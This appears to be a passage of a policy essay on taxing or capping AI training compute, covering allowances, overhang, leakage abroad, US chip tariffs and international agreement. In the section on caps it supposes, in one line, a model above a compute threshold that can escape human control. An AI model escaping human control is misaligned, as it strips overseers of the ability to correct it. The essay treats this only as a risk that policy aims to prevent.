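Some researchers would tax reckless behaviour instead of compute. Jensen and colleagues describe 2021 work by Han and others, which found that taxing unsafe development and subsidising safe development can each reduce risk, but that excessive taxes can suppress useful innovation. That analysis leaves out competition between countries. Taxing reckless behaviour also requires someone to tell safe development from unsafe, which a tax on compute does not. Jensen's summary of the 2023 model, *Compute pricing and the AI safety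 tax*, still concludes that changing the price of compute alone does not look especially promising, and that a discount for developers who pass a safety audit would probably work much better.

### Caps, permits and tradable allowances

A tax fixes the price of compute and leaves the quantity uncertain, while a cap does the reverse. felipecalerof argues that the choice between them should depend on how the harm grows. Suppose a government wants no training run above 10²⁷ FLOP and sets a tax that it expects to stop developers at 9 × 10²⁶, but they want compute more than it expected and go to 1.2 × 10²⁷. If the harm rises gradually, as it might with social disruption, the overshoot does a little more harm. If a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP can escape human control and a smaller one can't, the tax has failed completely. A cap would prevent this overshoot, but one set too low could cripple the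 industry.

The usual argument for a tax is that it stops the least valuable uses while letting the most valuable ones continue. But felipecalerof notes that the companies willing to pay most may also be the most dangerous, for example those using AI to speed up their own AI research.

Tradable allowances are meant to combine a fixed total with a market price. Bornstein and Bedi propose them for AI to lower emissions and give small companies and academics a better chance, not to protect against catastrophe. They describe two ways to hand out allowances for free. Under "grandfathering", each company gets a fraction of what it used in the past, so with a fraction of 0.9, a company that used 100 units gets 90. This limits the total but gives the most to the companies that were already biggest. Under "benchmarking", a company gets a standard number of allowances per unit of output. This rewards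 efficiency but would be nearly useless for slowing a race, because a developer that doubled its output would get twice the allowances.

A government could auction the allowances instead, which would raise money much as a tax does. But if a start-up sold its allowances to a frontier laboratory, the risk would still go up, even though total compute stayed the same. A permit for each large run would avoid this, because the holder could not sell it to a more dangerous project.

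### A cap with a tax below it

felipecalerof would use caps and a tax together. Each company would have a limit on the compute it could devote to R&D in a year. Just below the limit it would pay a progressive tax, one whose rate climbs as the company uses more. There would also be a separate cap on any single training run. The annual limit guards against harms that arrive suddenly, and the tax slows growth so that society has time to adapt to more gradual ones. The cap on single runs stops a company from putting its whole allowance into one enormous model, and it works immediately, whereas limits on research take longer to have an effect. A company could earn a higher R&D limit by showing that it can manage faster progress safely, which would give it a commercial reason to invest in safety.

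The limits would rise over time, mainly because of what felipecalerof calls an overhang. While a government holds development back, chips and algorithms keep improving, and the unused potential allows a jump when the restraint ends. If potential effective compute doubles every six months, a complete two-year pause leaves room for a sixteenfold jump. A constant 100% tax leaves room for only a twofold jump, however long it lasts. Companies also become willing to pay more as the technology improves, so under a tax they use some of the added potential before the restraint ends. felipecalerof concedes that this means the tax's slowing effect fades.

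A large overhang is a problem even if the government never lifts the cap, because the forbidden level becomes cheaper to reach every year. More companies and countries can then reach it, and the reward for cheating grows. A very long restriction might slow the overhang's growth, because chipmakers would sell less and learn less from production, but felipecalerof is unsure how much this would help.

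The cap on single runs gives some protection against companies that label research as inference, but they could still mislabel smaller experiments. A company could also split in two to claim two limits and, because the tax is progressive, pay a lower rate on each half. To prevent this, the authorities would have to add up the compute of related companies.

Even honest companies would learn from one another's published research, so limits on individual companies might not slow the field as much as intended. The limits also bind only the leaders, as felipecalerof admits, so followers can catch up. That could make the race more dangerous, since Jensen and colleagues find that developers tend to spend less on safety when they are evenly matched.

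## Leakage and international agreement

Some of those followers are in other countries, where an American tax on developers would not apply. Economists call it leakage when a taxed activity moves to a place or form that the tax does not reach. The harm continues, and the country with the tax loses the business. AI work can leak in at least four ways, and each hurts a different tax base most.

### How the tax leaks

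A tax on data centres is the most exposed to training abroad, because a developer can send a job over the internet to machines in another country and get the finished model back the same way. Chinese companies already rent the best American AI chips abroad because the United States bans their sale to China. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Tang, 2026) describes how the Singapore company Megaspeed supplies these companies with computing power from data centres in Malaysia and other parts of Southeast Asia. Companies that use Malaysian data centres to get around a ban would presumably also use them to avoid a very large tax.

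The evidence on smaller taxes is weaker. *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026), by the technology lobby group CCIA, estimates that a 25% tariff on chips and servers would act like a 15.6% tax on building an American data centre and put about $900 billion of planned investment at risk between 2027 and 2031. CCIA opposes the tariff, so its estimate may be high. The total also covers more than leakage. An earlier version, which put $450 billion at risk, included projects that companies would cancel, delay or build elsewhere, according to *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026). Only the projects built elsewhere are leakage, and someone who wants AI to slow down would count the cancellations and delays as successes.

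A tax on chip sales leaks when companies it doesn't cover design their own chips. An AI accelerator is simpler to design than a general graphics chip, and Bitmain, a Chinese maker of bitcoin-mining chips, has already moved into AI. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that Chinese-made chips now dominate China's own market. An American chip tax would not cover these chips. Their dominance doesn't show how buyers would respond to price alone, though, because export controls and Beijing's limits on imports contributed to it.

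A developer can't avoid a tax on its R&D compute by training abroad, because the tax applies wherever the company trains. The tax's main weakness is foreign rivals, who don't owe it and may also get the chips that taxed companies give up. CCIA says that the supply of critical inputs can't keep up with demand. Suppose factories can make 100 chips. American companies buy 70, and everyone else gets 30 but wants 50. If a tax cuts American purchases to 50, the factories still sell all 100, and the rest of the world gets 50. Other buyers certainly want chips. By May 2026, Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell more than 3.4 million to companies with Chinese ties, and the US government had approved 879,868, according to Huamani and Rugaber (2026), in *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*.

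Users can avoid a tax at the point of use by downloading open-weight models and running them on their own machines. felipecalerof notes that these models limit how high the tax can go. If a task costs a company $1 with a hosted model and would cost $1.30 with an open one, a tax above 30% gives the company a reason to switch.

### Existing charges on AI chips

Since 15 January 2026, the United States has charged a 25% tariff on advanced AI chips such as Nvidia's H200, under a law on imports that threaten national security. Stan explains that the tariff covers three customs codes and defines AI chips by their performance and memory bandwidth, so it doesn't apply to laptops. This shows that a chip tax, at least, can avoid the outcome Albrecht feared, a tax on everything with a processor.

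But the tariff has seven exceptions, one of which covers data centres. *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that $143.2 billion of processing units entered the US almost untaxed in the first half of 2026. At 25%, the tariff on them would have been about $36 billion. A safety tax would need almost the opposite rule, because the exemption applies only to data centres above 100 megawatts, and the largest training runs need sites of that size.

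The Commerce Department's report on whether to keep the exemption was due on 1 July, but CCIA still described it as under review on 23 October. A wider tariff may follow. Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick promised a broad tariff that would spare companies that commit to manufacturing in the United States.

The government also takes 25% of chip sales to China. The Constitution forbids export taxes, so the government collects its share as an import duty on chips that pass through the United States on their way to China. Importers can often reclaim a duty when goods leave the country, but this tariff allows no such refunds, according to Livingston International's *U.S. imposes 25% tariff on certain semiconductors*. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November, told House committees that the administration first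 proposed 50%. Huang suggested 15% and accepted 25%, according to BigGo Finance's *Nvidia Discloses That Revenue-Sharing Demand for China Chips Once Reached 50%* (2026).

The charge has raised very little. The US government licensed nearly 580,000 H200s for Chinese companies, but the US and Chinese governments both control these sales, and Nvidia sold few of the chips. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia had stopped selling AI chips to China by 18 November.

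Neither charge has safety as its stated aim. The White House proclamation cites national security and domestic chip manufacturing, and Reuters' *Trump imposes 25% tariff on imports of some advanced computing chips* (2026) also lists reducing reliance on Taiwan. The charges show that customs officers can tell AI chips from other chips, and that a chipmaker will agree to a 25% charge to reach a large market. They provide little evidence of how much a tax would reduce compute use, because governments have exempted or blocked most of the sales.

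### Ways to close the gaps

One remedy is to collect the tax from the few companies that design or make advanced chips. The tax would then be the same whether a chip went to Texas, Malaysia or Finland, and nobody would have to find out what the buyer used it for. But it would miss Chinese-made chips, and it would charge weather forecasters as much per chip as frontier developers. During a shortage, a modest tax would mostly reduce chipmakers' profits. The factories in the example would still sell 100 chips unless lower profits led the industry to build less capacity. The country that collected the tax would also take money from buyers all over the world, which would give other governments a reason to object and to fund their own chip industries.

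Another remedy is to tax a developer on all the compute it uses, wherever the machines are. Data centres abroad would have to tell the tax authority who their customers are. Tang explains that a rule the United States issued on 16 November requires overseas data centres serving companies from countries including China and Russia to identify their end users. Enforcing the tax would require similar records for American customers. A developer could still move its headquarters, but for a company with thousands of employees that is much harder than renting machines abroad.

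Donald Trump threatened a different solution on 20 November, a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres in other countries. He said the aim was to keep China from taking them. Deutscher (2026), in *Trump announces plan to tax US companies that build data centers abroad*, points out that nobody knows which buildings would count, because cloud companies run AI and other work in the same buildings. The tax could affect a lot of investment. Amazon's cloud business plans to invest €18 billion in Germany next year, partly in data centres, and Google has committed €13 billion to Finland. But the tax would fall on owners, so an American developer could avoid it by renting from a foreign owner.

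A border charge would extend the tax to foreign developers when they sold access to models trained in untaxed countries. The European Union already charges importers of steel, cement and some other goods for the carbon emitted in making them, minus any carbon price paid abroad. A charge on AI is harder to set because a company trains a model once and can sell it everywhere. Suppose the tax on a training run would have been $100 million, and the countries with the tax provide 40% of the model's sales. A charge in proportion to sales would collect only $40 million. If those countries charged the full $100 million, a developer with few customers there might stop selling to them. Neither version affects a developer that keeps its model for its own use or gives the weights away.

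### Where the money goes

A tax on use needs no border charge, because it treats foreign and domestic sellers alike. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes adding a percentage tax to the price of tokens. The AI company would pay the tax in the country where it bills the user. If the rate is 10% and a customer in Argentina buys $1 of tokens, Argentina gets ten cents, even if the data centre is in Texas. The cloud company that runs the model would check the token count. If it couldn't, it would assume a standard amount for that kind of model, and as a last resort auditors would get access to the model.

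Irwin and colleagues accept that a tax on FLOP may be easier to audit. But the country where the machines are located would normally collect it, so most of the money would go to the few countries that host a lot of compute. They suggest governments could combine the two taxes.

Irwin and colleagues are concerned with jobs and public budgets, so they want to tax AI according to how much human work it replaces. If a developer finds a way to produce the same 1,000 tokens with half the arithmetic, a FLOP tax falls by half, although the tokens replace just as much work. A token tax is the worse measure of risk from training, because a company that trains a dangerous model and uses it only internally sells no tokens. Irwin and colleagues would also exempt purchases by businesses. Like any tax on use, theirs would slow training only by reducing developers' revenue. If it cut research budgets by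 a tenth, the delay would be under a month, assuming that effective compute doubles every six months.

### Getting countries to agree

All these remedies work better when more countries adopt them, but each country has a reason to let others go first. Suppose two countries, A and B, can each tax compute. When either does, the risk of catastrophe falls for both, which is worth 2 to each. A country that taxes alone also loses ground worth 3 to the other. The table gives A's payoff first.

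| | B taxes | B does not tax |
|---|---|---|
| **A taxes** | 4, 4 | −1, 5 |
| **A does not tax** | 5, −1 | 0, 0 |

If country B taxes, country A gets 5 by not taxing and 4 by taxing. If B doesn't tax, A gets 0 by not taxing and −1 by taxing. A therefore does better by not taxing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both end up with 0, though each would get 4 if both taxed. The numbers are invented, but the same reasoning applies whenever the competitive ground a country loses by taxing is worth more to it than the safety its own tax provides.

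The hackathon entrants thought it naive to trust every country to apply their formula honestly, so they proposed an international organisation, perhaps under the United Nations, modelled on the World Trade Organization and the body that enforces the chemical weapons ban. It would adjust the tax and negotiate how to share the revenue, some of which might go to poorer countries. That could help countries that had already agreed to tax compute, but it would do little to persuade the United States or China to join, since they would be paying in.

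In 2015, the economist William Nordhaus proposed a stronger incentive for countries to cut carbon emissions. Those that did would form a club and put a tariff on imports from everyone else. In Nordhaus's simulations, small tariffs were enough to hold a large club together, but only very weak agreements survived without them. In the example, a penalty of 2 reduces A's payoff for staying out from 5 to 3 when B taxes, so A does better to join. But if B isn't taxing, nobody imposes the penalty, and A still does best to stay out. The first members therefore have to join at the same time, perhaps through a treaty that takes effect only when both have ratified it.

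Penalising a superpower would also be hard. Irwin and colleagues recall that the United States threatened European countries with tariffs when they taxed digital services. They think a regional coalition could resist this pressure better than one country, as the EU did when it passed its privacy and AI laws over American opposition. A European club could tax the use of AI in Europe, but it would have few frontier developers to slow down. Its best leverage is probably the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips.

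Experience with carbon pricing is more encouraging about leakage than about international agreement. Economists' models often predict that 5% to 20% of the emissions cut by a group of rich countries will reappear elsewhere. Studies of the EU's carbon market have mostly found little sign of this, though for years the price was low and industries exposed to foreign competition got free allowances. AI computing would probably move abroad more easily than heavy industry, because companies are constantly choosing sites for new data centres and can deliver the output by cable, whereas steelworks last for decades and cement is expensive to ship.

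International agreement on carbon pricing has come slowly. Finland introduced the first carbon tax in 1990, and carbon prices still cover less than a third of the world's emissions. In October 2025, governments postponed a vote on a worldwide shipping emissions charge by a year, after the United States threatened the charge's supporters with tariffs and other penalties. The EU's border charge has been more effective at spreading carbon prices. Turkey, for example, has been setting up its own carbon market, partly so that its exporters pay at home instead of in Europe.

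Members of any agreement would have to check one another's compute. Irwin and colleagues note that large cloud companies already record how much compute their customers use and whether it is for training or running models. When a company uses its own machines, no outside company keeps such records. The hackathon entrants would require it to keep its chips' logs for at least a year, and would treat removing a chip's logging function as serious tax evasion. Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced chips, and secure hardware that can confirm what a chip has been doing, but present both as research problems.

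Even tracking the chips is difficult. Megaspeed is suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China, despite an outright ban. A treasury may tolerate such leakage, because if 5% of chips disappear it loses about 5% of the revenue, but a government that fears losing a race will worry much more about who has the missing chips.

### If China does not join

felipecalerof has two replies to the objection that slowing down is pointless if China won't. The first is that political attitudes may change enough to make an international agreement possible. The two governments do at least talk. When Trump left for Asia on 16 November, he expected to meet Xi Jinping for the third time in 2026. But trade dominated the relationship, and Washington issued its new rule on remote access the same day.

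The second reply is that the United States may gain a wide enough lead to act alone. In the example, it would then lose less ground by taxing alone. If that ground is worth 1 instead of 3 and China doesn't tax, the United States gets 1 by taxing and 0 by not taxing. If China does tax, the United States gets 4 by taxing and 3 by not taxing. It would therefore tax whatever China did.

However, the tax would reduce the lead that makes it feasible. If effective compute doubles every six months, a constant 100% tax would set a country back about six months, so a country that was a year ahead would have six months left. A tax that kept rising would eliminate the rest. The lead would shrink faster if Chinese companies could buy or rent the chips that American companies gave up, so a country acting alone would also need tight export controls. A wide lead also makes the outcome described in the first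 reply less likely, because China would be agreeing to stay behind.
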